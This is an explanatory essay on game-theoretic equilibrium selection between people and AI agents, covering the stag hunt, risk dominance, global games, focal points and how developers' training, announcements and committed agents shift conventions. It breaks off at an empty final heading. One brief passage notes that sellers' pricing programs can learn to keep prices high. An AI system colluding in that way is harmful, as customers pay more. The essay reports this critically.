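# Equilibrium selection between people and AI systems, and whether developers can shape focal points

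## Games with more than one stable outcome

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory concerned with which outcome people reach when several would be stable once reached. For example, suppose two hunters set out together after a stag and lose sight of each other in the woods. Neither can bring down a stag alone. Either can catch a hare alone, but both would prefer a share of the stag. Whether each hunter should keep to the plan depends on whether the other does, and neither knows whether the other will.

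A person and an AI system can end up in the same position. Someone who shares a project with an AI agent can build on their original plan, which works only if the agent sticks to it too, or take the safer option of finishing a smaller piece alone. Either approach can become a habit. One may be better for the person, but that alone does not determine which habit forms. The system's developer may be able to influence the outcome, and may have its own preference.

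Game theorists call such a situation a game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome for any reason, including money or guilt. Standard theory never compares payoffs between players, so a payoff of 4 each does not mean that both are equally happy.

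A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may randomise. Many games have more than one, and some have infinitely many.

### The stag hunt

The hunters' story comes from Rousseau. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns payoffs to it: 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

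| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt Stag, a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt Hare, a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. Nobody wants to move alone in either case, so both are equilibria. The mixed cells are not, since there the lone stag hunter would rather have a hare and the hare hunter would rather have joined in. These are the game's two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomising. (There is also a third, in which each hunter picks Stag with probability 3/4. It pays only 3 on average, no better than Hare.)

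Both hunters prefer the equilibrium in which both choose Stag, but it is not obvious that either should aim for it. A hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare expects 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare, which makes both choosing Hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. In Skyrms's account, the hunters lack trust. He found the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

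### Matching, conflict and the prisoner's dilemma

A purer version of the problem has no safe option. Suppose two people each say "heads" or "tails" and win equal prizes if they match. Both matches are equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either one. Nash's paper includes a game of this kind, in which each player gets 1 for a match and minus 10 for a miss. He labelled it "unsolvable" in the technical sense that if the two players follow different equilibria, the result is not an equilibrium.

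The battle of the sexes is named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described trying a version on acquaintances and students. If both players said heads, A got 3 dollars and B got 2. If both said tails, the prizes were reversed. If their answers differed, neither got anything. Of 22 people in A's role, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's role, even though B got more if both chose tails.

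Schelling took this as a success for tacit coordination, and it was, but the players gained unequally. An A and a B drawn at random from those answers would match about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. A would earn 1.66 dollars on average, and B would earn 1.25, the same as from coin tossing. The sample was small and informal, so the exact figures carry little weight, but the convention that heads comes before tails gave nearly all of the gain to the player it happened to favour.

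Nash had noticed something similar. In one of his examples, the two players receive 1 and 2 at one equilibrium and 2 and 1 at the other, and he remarked that empirical tests tended toward the first. However, the first option was safer for both players, because after a mismatch the player who had chosen it lost 1, while the player who had chosen the second lost 4.

The prisoner's dilemma resembles these games, but when played once it has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing to select. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers in separate cells each choose whether to confess or stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting. With Skyrms's numbers, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Each robber does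 better by defecting whether the other cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (2 rather than 1), so the equilibrium is for both to defect.

Researchers can learn something about people's preferences and beliefs when they cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. If a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than betray one for extra money, that player's real payoffs differ from the monetary ones. Two such players are in effect playing a stag hunt, where each player's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do. An observer who knows only the monetary payoffs cannot tell which game they are playing. So a finding that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person in a one-shot dilemma is useful, but it is not a finding about equilibrium selection.

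### What repetition changes

In a repeated version of the game, the same two players have a 0.6 chance of playing another round after each one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Skyrms considered only two strategies for this longer game. Always Defect defects in every round, while Trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round.

Over an expected 2.5 rounds, two Trigger players each earn 3 per round, for a total of 7.5, and two defectors each earn 2 per round, for a total of 5. When a Trigger player meets a defector, the defector earns 4 in the first round and the Trigger player earns 1. Both then earn 2 per round for the remaining 1.5 expected rounds, which brings the defector's total to 7 and the Trigger player's to 4.

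| | Other plays Trigger | Other plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| Always Defect | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

The best reply to Trigger is now Trigger (7.5 versus 7), and the best reply to Always Defect is Always Defect (5 versus 4), so the dilemma has become a stag hunt. This change depends on the chance of meeting again. With these payoffs, if that chance is below 0.5, the one-time gain from betrayal is larger than the later loss, and the game stays a dilemma.

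Allowing more strategies creates more equilibria. The threat of permanent defection can sustain many outcomes, including ones in which the players cooperate only some of the time or one does better than the other, as long as each player gets at least what constant defection would bring and the future matters enough to them. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2016) survey of the experiments, quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called this result "an embarrassment of riches".

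In theory, this cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last. Neither has any future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. In comments on their draft, Nash distinguished games with a fixed end from games in which another round is always possible. He also doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

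Experimenters now create open-ended games by letting chance decide after each round whether to go on, a method that Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. Not every such game can test equilibrium selection. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran six versions with 266 New York University undergraduates, combining two chances of continuing (1/2 and 3/4) with three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48 points). Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of continuing is at least 0.72 for the lowest reward, 0.40 for the middle one and 0.08 for the highest. Defection is therefore the only equilibrium when the reward is 32 points and the chance of continuing is 1/2. The other five versions allow both cooperation and defection, so only they can show which one people settle on. Experiments with language models also need to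 be checked for more than one equilibrium.

### Schelling's meeting question

Schelling's best-known demonstration that something other than payoffs can determine the outcome dates from the 1950s. He asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City the next day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Every place and time works equally well if the other person picks it too. Many people gave the same answer, which the American Economic Association reports as noon, under the clock at Grand Central. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an outcome players converge on because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice.

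The station had no special merit as a meeting place. In the 2005 interview *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling told Steelman that many of his respondents were Yale students at a time when most New England colleges took only men or only women. Couples met in New York, where the trains ran to Grand Central, and they waited at the information desk. When he asked later students the same question, they "almost never" gave that answer.

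A focal point belongs to a group of people at a particular time, so a person and an AI system may not share one. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a focal point as the equilibrium with the highest salience, where salience is how much an option stands out for reasons other than its payoff. Guaranteeing a single focal point then requires strong assumptions, namely that the players rank the options by salience and break ties in the same way. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which Grand Central is the textbook answer, so it might well choose Grand Central while a present-day student chooses Times Square.

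### Who is playing, and what a developer can change

A player in game theory doesn't have to be human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists want the theory to cover any agent whose choices fit a pattern of preferences, including people, bees, firms and countries. An AI model can qualify. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cautions that a theory of how people and AI systems interact has to allow for their differences in cognitive make-up and resources.

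When someone negotiates or plays a laboratory game directly with a model, it is natural to treat the model as the player. When the model acts on a user's behalf, the user is the better candidate, and choosing which AI to send is one of the user's moves. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) analyses such a game, in which people may hand their decision to a "moral" AI that always cooperates. When others can see that choice, it commits the user to cooperating. Some people who would cooperate only with cooperators then adopt the moral AI, and others like them respond by cooperating. As a result, cooperation starts in populations that have too few such people to start it without the AI.

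The developer can also be a player, with profits at stake. More often its role is like that of the department store management in Schelling's example, which posts a sign telling separated customers to meet at the information booth. The sign doesn't change any payoffs. It works because each customer expects the other to follow it, whether or not either likes the booth. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," Schelling wrote. In another of his questions, two people had to agree, without talking, on how to divide $16 that one had lost and the other had found. A mediator with no power over either suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 respondents wrote down the suggested split.

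A developer has five main levers. Training shapes how a model behaves across all its conversations. Prompts, the text a model receives before it answers, can shape its behavior case by case, sometimes by accident. In one transcript from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a model had to match another player's choice without communicating. It picked the option called Alpha, reasoning that Alpha came first in the alphabet and in the description, so the writer of the description had in effect determined the choice. Disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI, and perhaps what kind. Defaults determine what happens when nobody chooses. Published rules state in advance how a model will act.

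Training a model may achieve little unless users know about it. If a developer trains a model always to hunt Stag but tells no one, a wary user still hunts Hare and the model gets 0. If the user knows of the policy and believes it, Stag becomes the user's best reply. A player who expects that reply has no reason to abandon the policy, so an announcement can be self-enforcing in a stag hunt. It cannot be in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the player who promised to cooperate still does better by defecting. The promise therefore needs backing, such as training that outsiders can verify. In a battle of the sexes, the developer's announcement also determines who gets the larger prize.

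An outcome that suits the players may not be good for everyone else, because a game's payoffs cover only its players. The two bank robbers do best together by cooperating and staying silent, but that outcome is bad for the bank and anyone they rob next. Sellers whose pricing programs learn to keep prices high are cooperating in the same sense, and their customers pay more as a result.

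## Theories of choice: payoff, risk and salience

Two outcomes of the stag hunt are stable by Nash's definition, which gives no way to choose between them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this problem in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which sets out a procedure for selecting one equilibrium in every finite game. The procedure uses only the game's mathematical structure, so the result doesn't depend on who the players are, what the options are called or what happened last time.

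The procedure relies on two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. In the stag hunt they point in opposite directions.

### The two criteria on the stag hunt

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium and gives some player more. The hunters get 4 each when both choose Stag and 3 each when both choose Hare, so Stag is payoff-dominant.

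Risk dominance accounts for a hunter's doubt about her partner. Suppose she thinks he will choose Stag with probability p. Stag then gives her an average payoff of 4p and Hare gives her a certain payoff of 3, so Stag is worth choosing only if p is at least 3/4. If she is 70% sure that he will choose Stag, she should still choose Hare.

The same threshold follows from what a player loses by abandoning an equilibrium alone. A hunter loses 1 by leaving the Stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the Hare equilibrium. The threshold is the loss from leaving Hare divided by the sum of the two losses, 3/(1 + 3), or 3/4. Harsanyi and Selten ranked the equilibria by multiplying the two players' losses at each one. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for Hare, so Hare is risk-dominant. Multiplying avoids any comparison between one player's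 payoffs and the other's. If one hunter's payoffs were ten times larger, both products would be ten times larger, and Hare would still be risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten proved that only this ranking meets four conditions, which van Damme (2002) lists in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium*. The ranking must always produce a result, which may be a tie. The result must be a tie when the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria. Making an equilibrium more attractive to a player must never lower its rank. Two games must have the same result if, for every possible belief about the other player, each player's best choice is the same in both games.

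Payoff dominance violates the last condition. Suppose each hunter loses 2 whenever the other hunts Stag, perhaps because stag hunters trample the other's crops. Two stag hunters now get 2 each, and two hare hunters still get 3 each. Neither hunter can avoid the loss by changing her own choice, so the threshold is still 3/4 and the products are still 1 and 9. But Hare is now payoff-dominant as well as risk-dominant. Two players deciding together would therefore switch from Stag to Hare, even though the loss gives a player deciding strictly for herself no reason to change her choice.

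Harsanyi and Selten also described how a hunter might arrive at her beliefs. Each hunter assumes that her partner already knows the right choice, and she assigns some probability to that choice being Stag. She chooses Stag only if this probability is above 3/4. Her partner doesn't know her probability, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and forecasts that she will choose Stag with probability 1/4. Given that forecast, his expected payoff is 1 from Stag and 3 from Hare. Both hunters reason this way, so both hunt Hare.

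### Why they put payoff first

Despite this, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority and chose Stag. They assumed that rational players can rely on each other to be rational as a group. Both hunters can see that Stag is better for both, so neither should expect the other to settle for less. A defender could add, following Schelling, that the hunters know they would agree on Stag if they could speak, so they can choose it without speaking.

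Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) argued in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. They asked readers to imagine a bet that pays $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. Both win if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the other will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believed that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

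With more than two players, payoff dominance has a further difficulty, because the outcome that is best for the whole group may not be stable if some members can make a side deal. In an example from van Damme, one of three players moves first and can either end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play on. Those two can then coordinate on an outcome that gives all three players 2, or on one that gives the two of them 3 each and the first player nothing. Playing on and getting 2 each is an equilibrium, and it is better for everyone than stopping. But once the first player has let them play on, the other two both prefer the outcome that gives them 3. A first player who foresees this ends the game and takes 1.

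### Aumann's argument about cheap talk

If the hunters could talk beforehand, one might expect the problem to disappear. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it might not. His subject was cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reproduces his game, which with the options renamed is:

| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
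|---|---|---|
| Hunt Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunt Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Stag is payoff-dominant and Hare is risk-dominant, as before, but here Stag is worth choosing only if a hunter is at least 7/8 sure that her partner will choose it too. A hare hunter also now does better if her partner hunts Stag (8 rather than 7). A stag hunter wants her partner to hunt Stag too, since she then gets 9 rather than 0. So a hunter will say "I'll hunt Stag" whatever she plans to do. Because her partner knows this, Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt Stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

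The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. They called a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. A promise to hunt Stag is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes her gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But she would like him to believe her even if she were lying. Farrell thought that much depends on when she decides. Aumann's argument is compelling if she has already settled on Hare when she speaks, but if she speaks before deciding, she may persuade herself as well as her partner to hunt Stag. Schlag and Vida (2015) later built a theory of credible communication that treats talk about future plans and talk about past actions separately, and Charness found in the laboratory that the order of speaking and choosing mattered.

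Aumann's argument does not apply to Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, in which hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading her partner. Whether a promise is credible can therefore depend on what the speaker gets if the listener trusts her and she breaks it, even though that payoff seems irrelevant.

A developer might announce that its AI agent will stick to joint plans. If the developer earns revenue from users' reliance on the agent even when the agent abandons a plan, it would make the announcement whether or not it was true, so users learn little from it. The announcement is more informative if the developer loses money when its agent abandons a plan, for example because it has to refund users.

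Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book and conceded that players cannot be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is, from the start, "part of the rationality concept they are using". In a 1993 paper that Charness quotes, Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". His replacement theory, set out in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi 1995), measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from these measures how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one without comparing the equilibria's payoffs.

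### Global games

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived risk dominance without the seemingly arbitrary belief that a hunter's partner might do anything. They assumed instead that the players are slightly unsure about the payoffs. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player privately observes them with a small error.

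To apply the argument to the hunters, suppose a hare's value h is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, while a shared stag is still worth 4 to each hunter. Each hunter estimates h with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and neither sees the other's estimate.

A hunter whose estimate of a hare's value is above 4 hunts Hare whatever she thinks her partner will do, because she expects a hare to be worth more than a share of the stag. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts Stag, because she expects a hare to be worse than going home with nothing. Between 0 and 4, her best choice seems to depend on what her partner does.

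Suppose a hunter's estimate is exactly 4. Her partner's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so there is at least an even chance that he is hunting Hare. Stag is therefore worth at most 2 to her, while Hare is worth about 4, so she should hunt Hare. With errors of this size, the same reasoning applies to every estimate down to about 3.85.

Her partner can work this out too, so a hunter at 3.85 now has to allow for at least an even chance that her partner is hunting Hare, and Stag is again worth at most 2 to her. This second round extends the Hare range down to about 3.73. Further rounds lower the boundary until it reaches 2, where an even chance that her partner hunts Stag makes Stag worth as much as Hare. The same reasoning from the other end extends the Stag range up from 0 until it also reaches 2.

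So the only plan that survives is to hunt Stag if the estimate is below 2 and Hare if it is above 2. Risk dominance also switches at 2, because the loss from deviating is 4 − h at the Stag equilibrium and h at the Hare equilibrium. In Skyrms's matrix a hare is worth 3, so both hunters would get an estimate close to 3 and hunt Hare. Smaller errors make each step shorter, so more steps are needed, but the boundary stays at 2.

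Two hunters who both see a 3 are certain that the stag is the better prize, but they lack common knowledge of this, which requires that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A hunter with an estimate of 3 knows that her partner's could be as high as 3.2, and a partner at 3.2 would have to allow that hers could be 3.4. By the sixth step the chain has passed 4, where a hunter goes after hares whatever her partner does. If the estimates had no errors, the chain would not start and there would again be two equilibria.

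Morris and Shin (2000), in their survey *Global Games*, describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences. They also give a shortcut for games with many players who each choose between two options. As the errors become negligible, each player should act as if every possible share of the others choosing Stag, from none to all, were equally likely. With one partner, this means even odds that the partner chooses Stag. The even-odds test for risk dominance therefore follows from the analysis rather than being assumed for convenience.

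Morris and Shin also explain why financial markets often react strongly when a central banker merely repeats a known policy. The reaction can be reasonable because traders care about what other traders will do, and each of them learns from a public statement what the others have just heard. Similarly, a notice that a user and an AI agent both receive at the start of a shared task helps them coordinate more than the same facts given to each separately.

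The result is clear for two players with two options each but less clear for larger games. Suppose three hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag worth 4 to each, and a hare is worth 1.4. Let x be the hare's value as a fraction of a stag share, which is 0.35 here. Under the Harsanyi–Selten calculation for this kind of game, which van Damme sets out, the hunters should choose Stag if (1 − x)² is greater than x. Here (1 − x)² is about 0.42, so they should choose Stag. Under the global-games calculation, they should choose Stag only if x is below 1/3, so they should choose Hare. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extended the uniqueness result to many players and many options, in games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. However, the outcome can then depend on fine details of the errors, which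 a developer would rarely know about its users.

A rule that picks one equilibrium from the structure of a game alone also cannot be consistent across all games. As van Damme reports, Norde and colleagues proved in 1996 that any equilibrium of a game can be turned into the only equilibrium of some larger game. For example, if a rule selects Hare in the two-player stag hunt, one can add players so that the enlarged game has a single equilibrium, in which the original two hunt Stag. The rule must then select Stag for them in the enlarged game. But once the added players' equilibrium choices are fixed, the two hunters face the original stag hunt, for which the same rule selects Hare.

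### From payoffs to labels

Neither criterion helps in Schelling's game of heads and tails, where A would rather match on heads and B on tails. With prizes of 3 and 2 dollars, the products of deviation losses are equal (3 × 2 and 2 × 3). Harsanyi and Selten required a symmetric solution in such cases, so the players randomise. A would say heads with probability 3/5, and B would do so with probability 2/5. They would match 48% of the time and earn an average of 1.20 dollars each.

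Schelling's respondents did better than that in both roles, because most of them said heads. They used the kind of information that Harsanyi and Selten exclude. Schelling argued that players look for a clue in whatever sets one option apart, such as its name, its position or a precedent.

Level-k reasoning is one explanation of how a player gets from noticing a clue to acting on it. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player guesses what a level-0 player would pick and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 player, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, players expect others to be a mixture of lower levels. In both theories, people coordinate because they have similar ideas about what an unreflective person would do.

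The other answer is team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed. A team reasoner asks "Which rule would work best for us if we both followed it?" rather than "What should I do, given what you'll probably do?", and then does her part.

The two theories often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones. Suppose there are four boxes, and two players win a prize if they choose the same one. Three boxes pay 10 each and one pays 9. The boxes look alike and each player sees them in a different order, so nothing distinguishes one 10 from another.

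A level-1 player expects her partner to pick at random, so she would get 10/4 = 2.50 on average from a 10 and 9/4 = 2.25 from the 9, and she chooses a 10. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose one of the three 10s, so she also chooses a 10. They match a third of the time and earn 3.33 on average. Team reasoners notice that "choose a 10" is a poor rule because three boxes fit it. They follow "choose the 9", which identifies a single box, and earn 9 every time.

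If a team reasoner meets a level-k player, the team reasoner chooses the 9 and the level-k player chooses a 10, so they never match. Each would do better with a partner who reasoned the same way, even if both used the less successful method. A model that predicts people's first impressions well could therefore fail with a user who is looking for a rule that both can follow.

Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can also predict different outcomes in the stag hunt. If level-0 hunters choose at random, hunters at every higher level hunt hares, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium. If more than three quarters of level-0 hunters are drawn to Stag, hunters at every higher level hunt Stag instead. Team reasoning leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because "both hunt Stag" is the best rule. It is close to what Harsanyi and Selten assumed when they gave priority to payoff dominance, and it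 faces the same difficulty. A team reasoner who meets a hare hunter gets nothing, so she still needs some assurance that her partner will hunt Stag.

The experimental evidence does not favour a single theory. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People may well switch between the two kinds of reasoning.

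### When one player is a person and the other a model

Both theories assume that the players see the options in much the same way. An appendix to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* makes this assumption precise by giving every equilibrium a salience score, with the focal point being the equilibrium with the highest score.

If both players use the same scores, there must be a highest score because the set of equilibria is finite, but two equilibria might tie for it. The appendix deals with ties by adding a small random amount to each score, drawn from a continuous range so that an exact tie has probability zero. Both players must see the same random amounts. If each player broke ties privately, they would choose the same one of two equally salient options only half the time. The players therefore coordinate partly through the shared random amounts, as the appendix acknowledges.

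If the players use different scores, there may be no focal point. With two equilibria, the first may stand out strongly to one player and the second to the other. Each player then confidently chooses a different equilibrium, and they fail to coordinate. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because neither player thinks there is a tie.

The players can coordinate even if their scores differ, as long as the same option scores highest for both. The appendix describes two situations in which this can happen. In the first, the options fall into groups whose members are interchangeable, and only one option is in a group of its own, like one red square among several blue ones. In the second, several options stand alone, as 1, 50 and 100 might among the numbers from 1 to 100, but both players find the same one most salient.

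The red square is easy to identify because it is the only one of its kind, but it is a less reliable focal point than it seems, since a player who simply likes blue may still pick a blue square. The players will coordinate on red if both look for an option they can tell apart from the rest, as a team reasoner would.

People and language models may score options differently. What stands out to a person depends partly on where they live and what they have done. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* found that models rely on cues that people rarely use, such as which option comes first in a list.

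People can coordinate well with each other, and copies of a model can too, even when people and the model coordinate poorly. Suppose that 90% of people asked to meet in New York would choose Times Square and 10% would choose Grand Central, while a model chooses Grand Central 90% of the time and Times Square 10% of the time. Two people choosing independently would meet 82% of the time, as would two copies of the model, but a person and the model would meet only 18% of the time. A developer that tests a model only against copies of that model therefore learns little about how well it will coordinate with users.

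One remedy is for the model to predict what people would choose and choose the same, which works if people don't change their own choices. But users who know they are dealing with a model may try to adapt to it. A person might then go to Grand Central, expecting the model there, while the model goes to Times Square to find the person. They miss each other even though each correctly predicted where the other would usually go. They need to agree on who adapts to whom, which is another coordination problem with two equilibria.

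A developer is well placed to settle who adapts to whom, because it can tell all its users that the model will try to choose as a typical person would. The users can then ignore the model's habits and follow their own. Someone still has to decide who counts as typical, and a user whose first thought differs from the typical one has to adapt.

### Whether salience explains anything

A sceptic might object that salience is just a name for whatever people chose. If the only evidence that Grand Central was salient is that people chose it, its salience cannot explain why they did.

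This is a fair complaint about explanations given after the event. When people have to match on a number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. A theorist whose principles include extremes and middles can explain any of the three, but would have had trouble predicting which one people would choose most often. Judgements of salience can also differ between judges. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, two AI models looked at maps marked with the spots where missing hikers had turned up. One model classed 36 of the 65 spots as focal, and the other classed only 19.

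The objection no longer applies if researchers measure salience before using it to make predictions. Bardsley and colleagues had people answer similar questions under three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to match a partner. Comparing the answers tests two predictions, either of which could be wrong. If people use level-k reasoning, the most common picks should also be the most common answers when people try to match. If they use team reasoning, people trying to match may settle on an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

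Much apparent team reasoning might have a simpler explanation, in which players assume that their partner picks at random and choose the best reply, with no need for a shared rule. Bardsley and Ule (2017) tested this in *Focal points revisited* with games in which the two explanations predict different choices, and the results did not fit the random-partner explanation.

A more direct test is to change something that doesn't affect payoffs, such as the order of a list, and see whether choices change in the predicted direction. If only payoffs mattered, choices should stay the same. This test is easy to run on a model, which can answer the same question thousands of times with the options shuffled. Developers face the same practical problem when they need to predict the effect of a new label or a reordered menu before users see it.

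These tests cannot provide a list of salient options that holds for everyone. Researchers have to find out what stands out to each group of people and to each model, and they may have to check again later. Schelling's later students no longer chose Grand Central, and retraining can change a model's choices much faster.

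## Theories of change: mistakes, learning and population shares

Harsanyi, Selten and Bacharach assumed that players reason their way to a choice. But people often settle into habits with much less thought. They try things, keep what works and copy others who seem to be doing well. Over time a population may arrive at a convention, which people follow because others do and which solves a recurring coordination problem. Evolutionary game theory studies which convention a population arrives at and how long it stays there.

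Suppose that members of a population play Skyrms's stag hunt in random pairs each round, and that everyone picks the option that would have paid more, on average, against last round's players. Stag pays more if over three quarters of the others hunted Stag. In a large population that starts with 80% Stag hunters, everyone soon hunts Stag, while in one that starts with 70%, everyone soon hunts Hare. The range of starting shares that leads to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Hare's basin is three times as wide as Stag's, but a population stays in whichever basin it starts in.

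### Counting mistakes

In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced a way to study the effects of players' occasional mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added mistakes to a finite population in which successful strategies spread. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players know only part of what others did in the past and choose the best reply to what they know. Because of mistakes, a population eventually leaves any equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

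Suppose 20 hunters each choose wrongly 10% of the time. If all normally hunt Stag, at least five must hunt Hare by mistake in the same round for the population to switch to Hare, which happens about once in 23 rounds. If all normally hunt Hare, at least 16 must hunt Stag by mistake in the same round for the population to switch to Stag, which happens about once in 3 trillion rounds. (Fifteen is not enough, because each of the 15 would have only 14 Stag hunters among 19 possible partners.) In a population of N people, switching from Stag to Hare takes about N/4 mistakes, and switching from Hare to Stag takes about 3N/4.

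If each person errs with a small probability ε, the chance of k mistakes in one round is roughly proportional to ε^k. Leaving Hare takes more mistakes than leaving Stag, so as ε shrinks, it becomes ever less likely by comparison, and the population spends almost all its time at Hare. Hare is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, but these hunters only need to know what others did last time to get there, without reasoning about each other's reasoning.

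People probably make mistakes less often when they stand to lose more. In that case, the size of the losses matters as well as the number of mistakes, as *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) shows. If the hunters switch one at a time, the first to leave Stag expects to lose 1, and each later one expects to lose slightly less, until the loss reaches zero at the threshold. Leaving Stag therefore takes N/4 mistakes with an average loss of 1/2, for a total of N/8. Leaving Hare takes 3N/4 mistakes with an average loss of 3/2, for a total of 9N/8. The ratio of 1 to 9 matches that of Harsanyi and Selten's products of deviation losses.

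### Adding machines that always hunt Stag

A developer could change these numbers by adding players that never give up on the stag. Let a share q of the population be machines that always hunt Stag, and suppose that people meet partners at random and cannot tell which ones are machines. If a share s of the people hunt Stag, the chance of meeting a Stag hunter is q + (1 − q)s. Stag pays once this reaches 3/4, so the share of people who must hunt Stag is (0.75 − q)/(1 − q). For a population of 100, the approximate numbers are:

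| Machines | People | Share of people who must hunt Stag | Mistakes to leave Stag | Mistakes to leave Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3/4 | 25 | 75 |
| 25 | 75 | 2/3 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 3/8 | 25 | 15 |
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Each machine reduces by one the number of mistakes needed to leave Hare. It doesn't change the number needed to leave Stag, because 25 people still have to hunt Hare. With 50 machines the two counts are equal, and with more than 50 the long run favours Stag.

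With 75 machines, Stag is the better choice for a person even if no other person hunts it. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2023) derives the general condition for this. In the paper's example, Stag is the better choice once a third of partners hunt it, so one machine for every two people is enough. The share of committed players needed to shift a population from one equilibrium to another is called its critical mass, which experimenters have also measured in groups of people and of language models.

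Guo and colleagues also considered machines that cooperate only some of the time. With the hunters' payoffs, adding machines helps only if they hunt Stag more than three quarters of the time. If they do so 70% of the time, a larger share of people must hunt Stag to make it the better choice, and once machines make up more than five sixths of the population, Stag is never the better choice. Machines that always hunt Hare do the most damage. In a population of 100, just over 25 of them make Hare the only equilibrium, whereas it takes about 75 machines that always hunt Stag to make Stag the only one.

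Copies of one model can also change their behaviour together, while the theory assumes that mistakes are independent. Imagine that half the players are machines, everyone hunts Stag, and a faulty update makes every machine hunt Hare. Stag now pays people only 2 on average, so they switch to Hare. The developer then restores the old version, but people keep hunting Hare because Stag still pays each of them only 2 while the other people hunt Hare. Half of the people would have to return to Stag at about the same time to undo the damage.

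### When people can recognise the machines

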